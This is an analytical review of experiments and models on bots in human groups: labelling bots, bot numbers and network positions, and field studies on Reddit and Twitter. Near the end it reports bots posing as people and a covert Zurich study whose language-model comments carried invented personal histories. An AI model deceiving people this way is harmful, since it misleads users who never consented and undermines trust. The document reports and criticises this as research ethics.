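People can know more or less about the bots in their group. Suppose Ana is in a group with Ben, Cho and a bot. She might see a notice that some players may be bots and have to guess which ones, or she might see a mark beside the bot that identifies it. With or without a notice, she also has beliefs about each player, and these can be wrong, as when she takes Ben for a bot.

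### Marked bots in the colour game

Shirado and Christakis tested disclosure in the colour game with 340 more people in 20 sessions. They used the same 20 networks and the arrangement that had worked best, with three bots at 10% noise in the best-connected positions. The software marked each bot with a "B", so people knew that bots were present and which of their neighbours were bots, but not how the bots chose colours.

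Groups typically took 153.4 seconds with marked bots and 103.1 seconds with hidden ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.435). The researchers conclude that the bots had the same effect when people could identify them. They call both figures means, but 103.1 is the median for the hidden bots, so 153.4 is presumably a median too.

That conclusion is too strong. The median for all-human groups was 232.4 seconds, so at face value marking the bots erased about 40% of the time they had saved. The test could also have missed a much larger loss. Groups with hidden bots solved the puzzle at roughly twice the rate of all-human groups. Even if marking the bots had eliminated this benefit, a comparison of 20 sessions with 20 would have detected the loss only a little more than half the time.

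Some people did react to the marks, but in opposite ways. One player tried to work more with the human neighbours, suspecting the bots already knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots resolve their other clashes. Reactions like these could cancel out in the average.

### Marked bots in the rewiring experiment

Shirado and Christakis ran eight more groups of their rewiring experiment in which they told people which neighbours were bots and which offers to drop a defector came from bots. They report that the bots still improved cooperation. This is better evidence than a failure to find a difference, because the benefit appeared again in new groups.

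The result doesn't show that marked bots helped as much as hidden ones. With hidden bots, cooperation rose by 19 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. If the rise varied as much across eight groups with marked bots, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages would extend about 19 points either way. Even if the averages were identical, marking the bots could have removed a good part of the benefit.

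Before deciding whether to drop someone, Ana could see that the person had just defected. An offer to cut the tie was equally useful to her whether it came from a bot or from the ordinary rules of the game, which is a reason to expect marks to matter little here. The researchers tested marks only with bots that offered to cut ties, so other kinds of bot might depend more on secrecy.

### One labelled player among four

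The four-player game provides a more precise estimate. Every group included one bot, and the researchers told some groups it was human and others it was an AI. People gave 0.5 fewer tokens out of 100 when the bot was labelled an AI, according to *Normative Equivalence in human—AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), another version of the paper on this game. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3.9 fewer tokens to 2.9 more, so it excludes differences above about 4 tokens, or a tenth of what people typically gave.

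The true limit is probably higher. Correcting for the similarity of people in the same group, as was done earlier for the bots' strategies, raises it to about 5 tokens. The model also adjusts for what each person gave in the previous round. A label that lowers giving in every round lowers that amount too, so the adjustment hides part of the effect. Allowing for both problems, the data rule out effects above about 7 tokens.

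A label can only affect people who believe it, and 44 of the 236 participants doubted that their group was as described. With those participants excluded, the estimated advantage of the human label was about 3 tokens, which was still not significant (P = 0.396).

### A known bot as the only partner

Labels had clearer effects when the bot was a person's only partner. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in effect a public-goods game for two. About half played with another person and half with a bot that learned during the game. In each case, the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and misled the others. This separated the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about their partner.

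People cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was true. Hidden bots therefore got more cooperation than humans did, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were dealing with a bot. People eventually cooperated as often with known bots as with known humans, but only because cooperation between humans had declined.

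The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human who had made the same moves. The label may therefore have changed how people interpreted their partner's behaviour, although the difference between rounds could also be due to chance.

The bots' own reactions may have contributed to the ten points. When a partner defected, the bot lowered its expectations and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but these people cooperated no more than others who knew they were playing with a bot.

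### Effects on the next partner

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested whether playing with a known bot affects how people treat someone else afterwards. In two experiments, 4,171 people made 83,411 decisions. Each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. The partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The person then played ten rounds with another human participant.

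The table shows odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 0.74 means that someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time cooperates about 43% of the time. With a ratio of 1.93, the same person cooperates about 66% of the time.

| Comparison | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First game: "bot" instead of "human" partner | 0.35 (0.21–0.60) | 0.52 (0.34–0.83) |
| Second game: after a "bot" instead of a "human" | 0.48 (0.37–0.64) | 0.74 (0.64–0.89) |
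| Second game: after tit-for-tat instead of random choices | 3.11 (2.09–4.56) | 1.93 (1.51–2.38) |
| Second game: after constant cooperation instead of random choices | 1.86 (1.24–2.66) | 1.60 (1.26–1.98) |

People cooperated less with a supposed bot, and then less with the next person too. The first partner's behaviour had a separate effect, about as strong for a supposed bot as for a supposed human. In Study 2, the ratios for the bot label (0.74) and for tit-for-tat play (1.93) multiply to about 1.4. A supposed bot that played tit-for-tat therefore left people more cooperative towards a stranger than a supposed human who chose at random, but less cooperative than a supposed human who played tit-for-tat. The benefit of tit-for-tat had faded by the fifth round with the new partner.

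Study 2 gives better estimates of the size of these effects. In Study 1, the researchers assigned whole sessions of about 50 people to the same condition, leaving only about five sessions for each of the eight conditions. They also paired people who had just had the same experience, so two players who had become less cooperative could reinforce each other. People who had played with a "bot" were more likely to doubt that their next partner was human. In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger assigned people individually and paired them at random. The average difference in suspicion disappeared, but the lower cooperation remained.

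The researchers suggest that reduced empathy explains part of this effect. Before the first game, people who expected to play with a bot reported less empathy for their partner. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, shrinking the effect by about a third. But they measured empathy and did not manipulate it, so some other difference between people could be responsible.

### When everyone else seems to be a machine

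In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play a 20-round public-goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but in some groups the researchers told each person that the other three were machines. Any difference between these groups and the rest therefore came from the false belief and from lower contributions discouraging others in the group.

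The table shows how much less people gave when they believed that all their partners were machines.

| What players could do after each round | Reduction in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
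| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the gap between people who thought their partners were machines and people who thought they were human closed only when players could use both. Having both options rather than one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the "machine" groups (P = 0.025). It lowered them by 1.0 in the "human" groups, though that could be chance (P = 0.170). About a third of the narrowing may therefore come from lower contributions in the "human" groups.

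When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round. They may have been testing how little they could give and still earn rewards. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this, although players used only 2 to 4% of their opportunities to punish. Makovi and colleagues found this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

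*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that language-model agents overcame the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This fits the finding that tit-for-tat made people more cooperative towards their next partner than constant cooperation did.

### Guessing which partner is an AI

The description game did not mark which partners were AI agents. After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of that person's exchanges. People guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were about half a point lower when people guessed that the partner was AI (coefficient −0.463, 95% confidence interval from −0.671 to −0.254).

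The belief that an AI wrote a description may not have caused people's reluctance to adopt it. They may have disliked the description first and guessed for that reason that an AI wrote it. The analysis adjusts for the description's length and for its similarity to the person's own and to the group's, but not for everything that makes a sentence sound artificial. It also treats each person's nine answers as independent. The ratings, collected after the game, measure how willing people said they were to adopt a description, not what they adopted during the game.

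In the group with eighteen agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI. That result comes from six people in one group. It could also reflect their incentives, because agents were their partners in more than three quarters of rounds and matching the agents' wording paid well.

### Do labels matter less in groups?

Labels may matter more in pairs than in groups, which could explain the mixed results. Someone with only one partner has to judge what that partner intends, while someone in a larger group can follow the general pattern of choices without asking who made each one.

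The results from pairs support the explanation based on intentions. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, people became less willing over time to cooperate with a bot that always cooperated than with a supposed human who did the same, and more willing to cooperate with a bot that always defected. Both results make sense if people feel less gratitude for a machine's generosity and less resentment of its selfishness. The colour game also fits this explanation, because nobody gained by letting a neighbour down, so intentions mattered little.

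Makovi and colleagues' players were in groups of four, yet the label had a clear effect, even when everyone could see each player's contribution. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, people saw only totals, and the label made little difference. So whether people can see each player's choices doesn't by itself determine whether the label matters.

The share of partners that people believe to be machines explains more of the results.

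| Experiment | Partners labelled as machines | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player game with a learning bot | 1 of 1 | About 10 points less cooperation |
| Two-player game with a fixed program | 1 of 1 | Less cooperation, also with the next partner |
| Public-goods game, four people | 3 of 3 | Lower contributions |
| Same game, exploratory groups | 1 or 2 of 3 | No difference found |
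| Public-goods game, three people and a bot | 1 of 3 | No difference above about 4 tokens of 100 |
| Rewiring game | About 1 of 5 neighbours | Benefit of the bots persisted |

When Makovi and colleagues told people that one or two of their partners were machines, contributions looked the same as when people thought everyone was human. This exploratory comparison is the most useful one because only the number of supposed machines changed, but the researchers had not planned it as a main test and could have missed a small effect.

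Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority protects a group from the penalty, but dilution could also explain the pattern. If the penalty is ten points when a player's only partner is a machine, dilution would reduce it to about three points when one of three partners is a machine. The four-player game can't rule out an effect that small.

Who receives the money may matter too. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that people mostly stopped caring about a machine partner's payoff when it went to the machine or to nobody. Many treated the machine like a person only when a human received its payoff. If Ana's group includes one machine and two other people, two thirds of the benefit her contribution gives to others still goes to people, but none does if all three partners are machines.

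Money can't be the whole explanation, since Harrell and Traeger cite earlier work in which people cooperated less with bots even when another person received the bots' earnings. People may also be unsure what they owe a machine. In five studies with 7,917 people, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, 2023) found that participants treated machines differently from humans who helped or punished others. Participants' trust depended on how widely they thought norms of cooperation were shared.

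These explanations account less well for the reluctance in the description game. Partners there earned money by agreeing, so they had little reason to fear a bot's intentions, and they earned as much for matching a bot's words as for matching a human's. An experiment could test these explanations directly by varying group size and the share of marked bots separately, and by paying the bots' earnings to people.

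### What this means for labelling rules

A disclosure rule could require a general notice that bots are present, or a mark on each bot. Helpful bots that make up a small minority of a group seem to keep at least some of their benefit when people can identify them, so there is little reason to exempt them. The downside of disclosure is clearer when a bot is someone's only partner.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might accept hidden bots in return for better cooperation, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen to avoid prejudice. But a bot cannot ask permission to hide without revealing itself, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hopes people will have a right to know in most situations that they are dealing with a bot, or at least when the interaction could cause material or psychological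 harm.

Wrong labels also harm people. In both experiments that described real humans as machines, those humans received less cooperation. A general notice that bots are present could have a similar effect by making people suspect one another, while accurately marking each bot would let them recognise the remaining players as human. None of these experiments compared a notice with marks, so it is unclear how much suspicion a notice alone would create.

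A label can also be meant to reduce a bot's influence. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding agents removes a resistance that protects people's own conventions. Labels might not be enough to preserve that resistance. In the naming game, Ana would still earn ten cents for matching a partner she knew to be a bot, so a labeled minority could still give her a reason to adopt its name. The experiments on committed minorities did not test this.

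## How many bots it takes and where they sit

Labels seem to matter less when bots are a small minority. To help show how small that minority can be and still change a group, the table compares the main experiments, ordered by the bots' smallest share of the players. A dash means that the game had no fixed ties or that their number is unknown.

| Task | Bots per group | Share of players | Share of ties | Position | Effect |
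|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring game, adaptive bot | 1 with 16 people | 6% | 12% at the start | Average, later the edge | More cooperation |
| Word search | 2 with 15 people | 12% | – | Between distant parts of the network | No clear change |
| Description game | 3 to 18 of 24 | 12.5–75% | – | Random pairs | Agreement rose, fell, then recovered |
| Colour game | 3 of 20 | 15% | 16% at the edge, at least 40% at the hubs | Edge, random or hubs | Faster only with 10% noise at the hubs |
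| Public-goods network | 4 of 24 | 17% | 33% | Spread out | Neighbours gave more or less, as the bots did |
| Unanimous board vote | 2 to 4 of 12 | 17–33% | 32–58% | Everyone sees everyone | Most groups changed their choice |
| Naming game | Varied, in groups of 20 to 30 | 17–31% | – | Random pairs | New name won from 25% upwards |
| Estimation | 5 to 80 with 20 people | 20–80% | – | Hidden in an average | More accurate as the share rose |
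| Four-player public-goods game | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | Everyone shares one pot | No clear change |
| Two-party vote | 6 of 24 | 25% | – | In selected polls | More deadlock |
| Rewiring game, simple bots | 16 with 16 people | 50% | 31% at the start | One tie each | Depended on the rule |
| Star ratings | 4 of 5 | 80% | – | Everyone sees the same table | Scores rose or fell with the bots' honesty |

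The confederates in the naming game may have been people rather than bots. The tie counts in the colour game are estimates. Each newcomer joined the network with two ties, so there were about 37 ties in all, and the three hubs typically had at least six each.

These results show no common threshold for how many bots it takes to change a group's behavior. One bot among 17 players raised cooperation, but one among four made no clear difference. In the rewiring game, 16 bots reversed the decline in cooperation with one rule but not with others. Some of the experiments that found no clear effect could have missed a modest one, but that can't explain why the same number of bots had such different effects.

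Three of the tasks varied the number of bots widely without changing their rule, and the effect differed in each. In the naming game, each person who switches gives others more reason to switch, so a slightly larger minority can make a big difference. In the estimation task, a correct answer helps whoever sees it, so accuracy improved gradually as bots were added. In the description game, agreement was lowest with intermediate numbers of bots, though only one group was tested at each number. Shirado and Christakis always used three bots in the colour game and left the effect of the bots' share to future work.

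### A model of cooperation with bots

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate how many bots are best for cooperation. Each position in the network has *k* neighbours and holds a bot with probability *p*. The remaining positions hold simulated people, who either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. In the simplest version, the donation game, a cooperator gives up *c* for each neighbour, who gains *b*.

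From time to time, a randomly chosen person copies the behaviour of a human neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours who earned more. Nobody copies a bot in the basic model, so bots influence people only by changing their earnings and their number of human neighbours. A tit-for-tat-like bot gives a neighbour who cooperates a net gain of *b* − *c* and one who defects nothing. A neutral bot neither gives nor receives anything.

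Suppose there are no bots, and Ben is about to copy either Ana, who cooperates, or Cho, who defects. Ana pays *c* for each of her *k* neighbours, and Cho pays nothing. But because people copy their neighbours, cooperators tend to be near other cooperators. In this model, Ana has one more cooperating neighbour than Cho on average, so she receives *b* more. She earns more than Cho if *b* > *kc*, that is, if the ratio of benefit to cost, *b*/*c*, exceeds the number of neighbours.

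Neutral bots reduce the number of people Ana has to pay. Ben is human, and a fraction 1 − *p* of her other *k* − 1 neighbours are too, so the condition becomes

*b* > *c* × [1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)].

Tit-for-tat-like bots also reward her, which adds (*k* − 1) × *p* × (*b* − *c*) to the left side. Solving for *p* gives the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation favoured:

((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots, and

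((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / [(*c*/*b*)(*k* − 1)] for neutral bots.

With four neighbours, the shares are as follows.

| Benefit divided by cost | Tit-for-tat-like bots | Neutral bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | None needed | None needed |

A few reciprocating bots are therefore enough only when cooperation almost succeeds without them.

The same reasoning shows why generous bots might fail. A bot that always cooperates gives Cho *b*, but Ana nets *b* − *c* because she loses *c* by cooperating with it. This loss exactly cancels her advantage from having fewer people to cooperate with, so the condition is again *b* > *kc*. In the basic model, no number of always-cooperating bots can make cooperation favoured.

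Both predictions fit the rewiring experiment by Shirado and Christakis, in which neither always-cooperating nor tit-for-tat bots stopped the decline. The benefit was twice the cost, and people started with 5.4 neighbours on average, including one bot. With those values, the formula requires about 39% of neighbours to be tit-for-tat bots, but only 18% were. The match is only suggestive because players could change their ties in the experiment but can't in the model.

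### Why more bots eventually stop helping

In this model, "favoured" means only that cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run. Fu and colleagues simulated a network of 800 positions with four neighbours each and a benefit 3.5 times the cost. For this case, their formula gives a cooperation rate of roughly 42% without bots. Tit-for-tat-like bots raise it to 50% when they fill 5% of the positions, to about 64% at 15%, and to a maximum of about 78% at around 40%. Cooperation rises gradually through the threshold, without the sudden change seen in the naming game.

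In the simulations, the best share of bots was between 40 and 50% for both kinds, and it was higher for neutral bots. That is more than "a few bots", but by the formula, filling 15% of positions with tit-for-tat-like bots already brings more than half of the possible gain.

Fu and colleagues explain the optimum in terms of clusters. A moderate number of bots separates cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots also separate people from cooperators they could have copied, so cooperation can't spread.

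In the formula, this happens because more bots leave people with fewer human neighbours to choose between. Someone with only one human neighbour can copy only that neighbour, so it no longer matters who earned more. Among people with any human neighbour, about 16% have just one when bots hold 40% of positions, rising to about 85% when bots hold 90%. Behaviour then spreads almost at random, and the cooperation rate falls back towards 50%. That is lower than with the best number of bots, but in this example still slightly higher than with none.

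That comparison covers only cooperation. When their share is best for cooperation, neutral bots raise the cooperation rate from about 42% to 56%, but people end up with about half as many partners and their average earnings from the game fall by roughly a third.

No people took part in this study. Fu and colleagues again found a threshold and an optimum in simulations that used language-model agents as the bots, with policies ranging from generous to harsh. The other players were still programs that copied successful neighbours.

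### Other models give other numbers

According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation in existing models. This seems to contradict the calculation for always-cooperating bots because the models make different assumptions about whom people copy. If people can copy bots, a bot that always cooperates gives them a constant example of cooperation. Fu and colleagues allow people to copy bots in an extension of their model.

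The effect of committed cooperators also depends on how much people care about earnings. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, explain that committed cooperators can help when people care less about earnings, because they make encounters with cooperators more common. When people copy only those who earn more, they become more likely to copy defectors who exploit the committed cooperators.

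He and colleagues studied third-party bots, which don't play the game. Each bot either raises or lowers every neighbour's earnings by the same amount, whether the neighbour cooperates or defects. In a population where everyone meets everyone, this doesn't change who earns more, and defection takes over.

Even impartial bots can help cooperation on a grid where each player has eight neighbours. Most isolated cooperators disappear early and the survivors form small clusters, so most bots end up next to defectors. Bots that take money therefore mainly hurt defectors. In an easy version of the game, 58% of players cooperated without bots. Cooperation stayed high when bots filled 10% of the grid and took from each neighbour the value of one mutually cooperative interaction. Bots that gave away the same amount reduced cooperation because they mainly subsidised defectors.

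Too many bots can lower people's earnings even if all the people cooperate. If one mutually cooperative interaction is worth 1 point, the average player earns 8 × 0.58 = 4.6 points without bots. When 10% of neighbours are bots that each take 1 point and all the people cooperate, the average rises to 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4 points. With 30% bots, it is only 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2 points, which is less than people earn without bots. The break-even point is about 21% bots.

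In a harder version of the game, cooperation stayed high only with a moderate number of bots that had a mild negative influence. The result also depended on people strongly preferring to copy higher earners. When people copied almost at random, the bots had hardly any effect.

### Do people behave as the models assume?

Experiments without bots have tested the condition that the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours, and the results conflict. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found that cooperation stayed high when the condition held, but decayed when the condition didn't hold or when the researchers kept shuffling the players.

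Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, placed 144 people in nine grids of 16, where each person had four neighbours. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, so the condition held, and they expected 45 to 60% of choices to be cooperative. Instead, cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30 and 40%. They also mention another experiment that met the condition but found little cooperation.

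The bot thresholds build on the same condition, so if people stop cooperating even when the model predicts that no bots are needed, its predictions of 5% or 17% can't be taken literally.

The assumption that people copy successful neighbours has mixed support. Players in five of the groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while players in the other four saw only the choices. A 10-point gap in earnings was associated with about 30% higher odds of switching between cooperation and defection when earnings were hidden, and about 90% higher odds when they were visible. People therefore seem to respond to a neighbour's success when they can see it. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that the gap may simply have provoked a stronger emotional reaction. The analysis also treats every decision as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

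People also respond directly to what their neighbours do. On the grids, they were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so, and when they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. Suri and Watts also found this response to neighbours in people next to generous bots, but a model based only on copying high earners leaves it out. The omission matters because the predictions of spatial models depend heavily on the network and on how players change their behaviour, as Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) point out in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*.

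Fu and colleagues derived their formula under weak selection, meaning that earnings only very slightly influence whom people copy. In their main simulation, an extra payoff equal to one round of mutual cooperation made a neighbour about 0.2% more likely to be copied. Grujić and Lenaerts measured far larger responses, though the two results are not directly comparable. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the weak-selection approximation may fail in realistic conditions.

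The model also describes a much longer process than any experiment. Each simulation ran for four billion steps, giving every simulated person several million chances to change their behaviour, while people in the rewiring game made 30 choices. A share of bots that makes cooperation more common in the long run may do little in half an hour, and a bot that slows an early decline may be useful even if its effect would eventually disappear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the connection between short experiments and long-run models as an open problem.

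Fixed ties are another simplification. People in changeable networks respond less to their current neighbours, and *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* suggests this is because even someone surrounded by defectors may cooperate to attract better partners. Placing bots at random is convenient for the mathematics, but a designer would rarely choose it.

### Why hubs suit some bots and not others

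A bot with many ties has more influence, but whether that helps depends on its rule. A hub is a good place for a bot that needs to disturb a stuck group, as in the colour game, because its random moves give more people a reason to react. A central position also amplifies unhelpful behaviour, such as too much or too little noise. When bots sat at the edge of the network, their level of noise made no visible difference to the number or duration of clashes.

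The colour game can't fully separate the effect of a bot's position from the effect of its number of ties. Moving three bots from the edge to the hubs more than doubled their share of ties. To test whether position itself matters, researchers could compare three hub bots with about nine edge bots, which would have a similar total number of ties. But nine bots would also replace nearly half of the people, so a larger network would make a better test.

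The adaptive bot in the rewiring game didn't need to stay in the middle of the group, because the changes it made to ties between other people remained after it had moved on. Its rule also kept it from becoming a hub, since it swapped each tie to a defector for one to a cooperator. As people added ties among themselves, a bot with about five ties would end up nearer the edge.

In other tasks, the number of neighbours matters less than who they are. Suri and Watts found that people with two generous bots as neighbours gave less than people with one, so spreading the bots out is probably better than clustering them. In the two-party vote, a bot should have the most influence when it appears in the poll of an opponent who is one vote away from seeing a different majority.

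A bot's position is hardly a factor in the naming and description games, because players met at random. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because it is the only arrangement known to bring a whole group to agreement within the time an experiment allows. They note that real communities have opinion leaders and bottlenecks, and suggest that network design could limit agents' influence. A threshold measured with random pairs may therefore not hold where a few people connect otherwise separate groups.

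*Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality* (2026) is a mathematical study of coordination between two types of player who differ in how rationally they choose. It shows that a designer looking for the best network can consider only networks made of blocks, in which the chance of a tie between two players depends only on their blocks. The designer would then choose a few densities of ties rather than every tie separately.

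### Finding a position without a map

The bots in the colour game chose colours using only what their neighbours showed them, and their success suggests that this local information is enough for that task. But the researchers needed a map of the whole network to put the bots at the hubs.

A bot that could move might find a hub without a map, because following a tie usually leads to a better-connected player. In the six-player network where Ana and Ben have three ties each and the other four players have one, a bot placed at random has a one in three chance of starting at a hub. If it then follows a random tie, its chance of being at a hub rises to 78%, because each of the other four players is tied only to a hub, and one of each hub's three ties leads to the other hub.

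The adaptive bot found its own position in the network by leaving defectors for cooperators, but to do this it had to know which players beyond its current partners had just cooperated. On a platform that doesn't reveal this, the bot would have to try new partners and drop those who defected, which would take longer.

Neither method would determine how noisy or generous a bot should be once it had found a position. Gächter suggests using experiments like the colour game to find the right location and level of noise for different networks and incentives. A bot could also adjust its noise as it played, for example by making fewer random moves when its neighbours' clashes were disappearing. The experiments with people haven't tested a bot that learns both where to sit and how to behave there.

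## From the laboratory to live platforms and widespread AI agents

In a laboratory game, everyone watches the screen and earns money by responding to the other players. People on a live platform can ignore a bot, and most of what they see comes from other sources. A few researchers have tested automated or scripted accounts on ordinary users of Reddit or Twitter.

### Awards from a bot on Reddit

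Reddit is a discussion site with many forums, where openly declared bots are common. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small reward makes Reddit users more active. They selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest forums and randomly assigned them to nine conditions of about 270 each.

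In eight of the nine groups, each user received a badge worth one dollar and a short private message. The ninth group received nothing. The sender appeared to be a person or introduced itself as a bot. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The researchers compared each user's activity over the next 12 hours with that user's activity in the week before.

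None of the awards increased the number or total length of users' contributions. People who received the bot's lottery award made fewer contributions than people without an award (P = 0.027) and wrote less in total (P = 0.009). The effect was small. The reported test statistics imply that a randomly chosen recipient of this award contributed more than a randomly chosen user without an award about 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the award had no effect.

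Even that small effect may be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons, but reported uncorrected P values after getting surprising results. They made 72 comparisons, testing eight kinds of award against no award on nine measures of activity, content and impact. If awards had no effect, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance, and four did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that awards have little effect than that a bot's award discourages people.

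Many recipients wrote back to thank the sender, and they did so more often when the sender seemed human. The researchers conclude that awards encourage direct communication between users. But these messages went to the researchers' own accounts, and people without an award had nobody to thank, so it is unclear whether the awards led users to talk more with one another.

### Hashtags and rebukes on Twitter

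Older experiments on Twitter found more influence. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) describe 39 bots that posed as people in the San Francisco area and had about 25,000 followers. In late 2014 the bots promoted eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu shots and one about high-fiving a stranger. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to attract that person too, so many people followed several bots.

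The researchers wanted to know whether people respond to repetition or to the number of different sources. In a "simple contagion", each message a person sees has the same chance ρ of persuading them to share it. After *k* messages, the chance that they have shared it is

1 − (1 − ρ)^*k*.

If ρ, the chance that a single message succeeds, is 1%, six messages have a 5.9% chance of success, whether one bot sends all six or six bots send one each. In a "complex contagion", the chance depends on the number of distinct sources and rises steeply near a threshold. The complex model fitted the retweet data better, whatever share of the bots' tweets the researchers assumed people had seen.

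However, nobody randomly assigned people to follow one bot or several. Someone who follows back every new account may also be quick to retweet, which could produce the same pattern. Mønsted and colleagues measured only retweets, so they can't tell whether anyone got a flu shot, and they don't report whether people kept using the hashtags after the campaign.

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, measured how long the effect of a rebuke lasted. He found 242 white men who had directed a racist slur at another Twitter user, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to a rebuke from one of four kinds of account. The rebuke reminded them that such language hurts real people. The four kinds of account combined a white or black cartoon portrait with either at most 10 followers or at least 500, which Munger had bought. He calls the accounts bots, but he vetted each recipient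 by hand, so the accounts resembled an experimenter's confederates.

Only rebukes from white accounts with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the 50 men who received these rebukes used it 0.26 fewer times per day in the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months there was no significant effect.

Each figure is an average over all the days since the start, so the effect faded faster than the figures suggest. A reduction of 0.26 uses per day over seven days totals about 1.8 uses, and 0.16 per day over fourteen days totals about 2.2. The reduction in the second week was therefore only about 0.4 uses, or 0.06 per day.

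The other rebukes may also have had an effect, but groups of about 50 were too small to detect it. Among the 84 men whose profiles included a real name or photograph, a rebuke from a black account with few followers increased use of the slur.

### Research without consent

The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in research, and the accounts that appeared human were as automated as the bots. Oda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards brought users no evident benefit. Munger didn't ask for consent either, and he didn't tell the men afterwards that they had been studied, partly because doing so would have identified him to people who harass others.

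A covert experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions, caused a much larger dispute. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models, some with invented personal histories. When the forum's moderators made this public in April 2025, they objected that users had not come there to be experimented on. The researchers replied that the test would be realistic only if users did not know about it. They later decided not to publish the results, so the experiment adds little to the evidence on bots.

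Further field research with bots on Reddit has become harder. Oda and colleagues report that attitudes to bots there have shifted and that the platform has become more aggressive towards them. Reddit "shadow banned" two of their own accounts, hiding the accounts' activity from other users.

### From twenty people to a society

Suppose someone argues that because three bots helped a group of twenty, a similar share of bots could steer a platform or a country. The argument depends on five assumptions:

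1. Groups of about twenty people behave like large populations.
2. People treat their own habits and beliefs like choices in a paid game.
3. Bots keep following one fixed rule.
4. Bots do not influence one another.
5. People respond in the same way after months as they did in the first hour.

#### Larger populations

Some behaviour looks similar in larger groups. In a cooperation game on grids of 16 people, cooperation fell to between 30 and 40%. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from a game with different payoffs on much larger networks. People cooperated in 37% of their choices on a grid of 625, and in 40% on a network of 604 that included hubs.

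A bot's reach is harder to scale up, because nearly everyone in a group of twenty is within a few ties of a bot, while most people on a platform may never see it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

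Influence that passes from person to person may not make up for this, since the public-goods experiments found that generous bots had no clear effect on people two steps away.

The number of bots needed also grows with the size of the group if their influence depends on their share of it. A quarter of a 24-person group is six accounts, while a quarter of a forum with a million active users is 250,000. But many online communities are small. In a neighbourhood forum where only twenty people post regularly, a handful of bots could reach the shares used in the laboratory. The experimental results should apply best to communities like this.

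#### Habits, beliefs and attention

People in the naming game had no reason to prefer the old name, but the men in Munger's experiment were probably more attached to their behaviour. About 30% of them replied to the rebuke, some with abuse.

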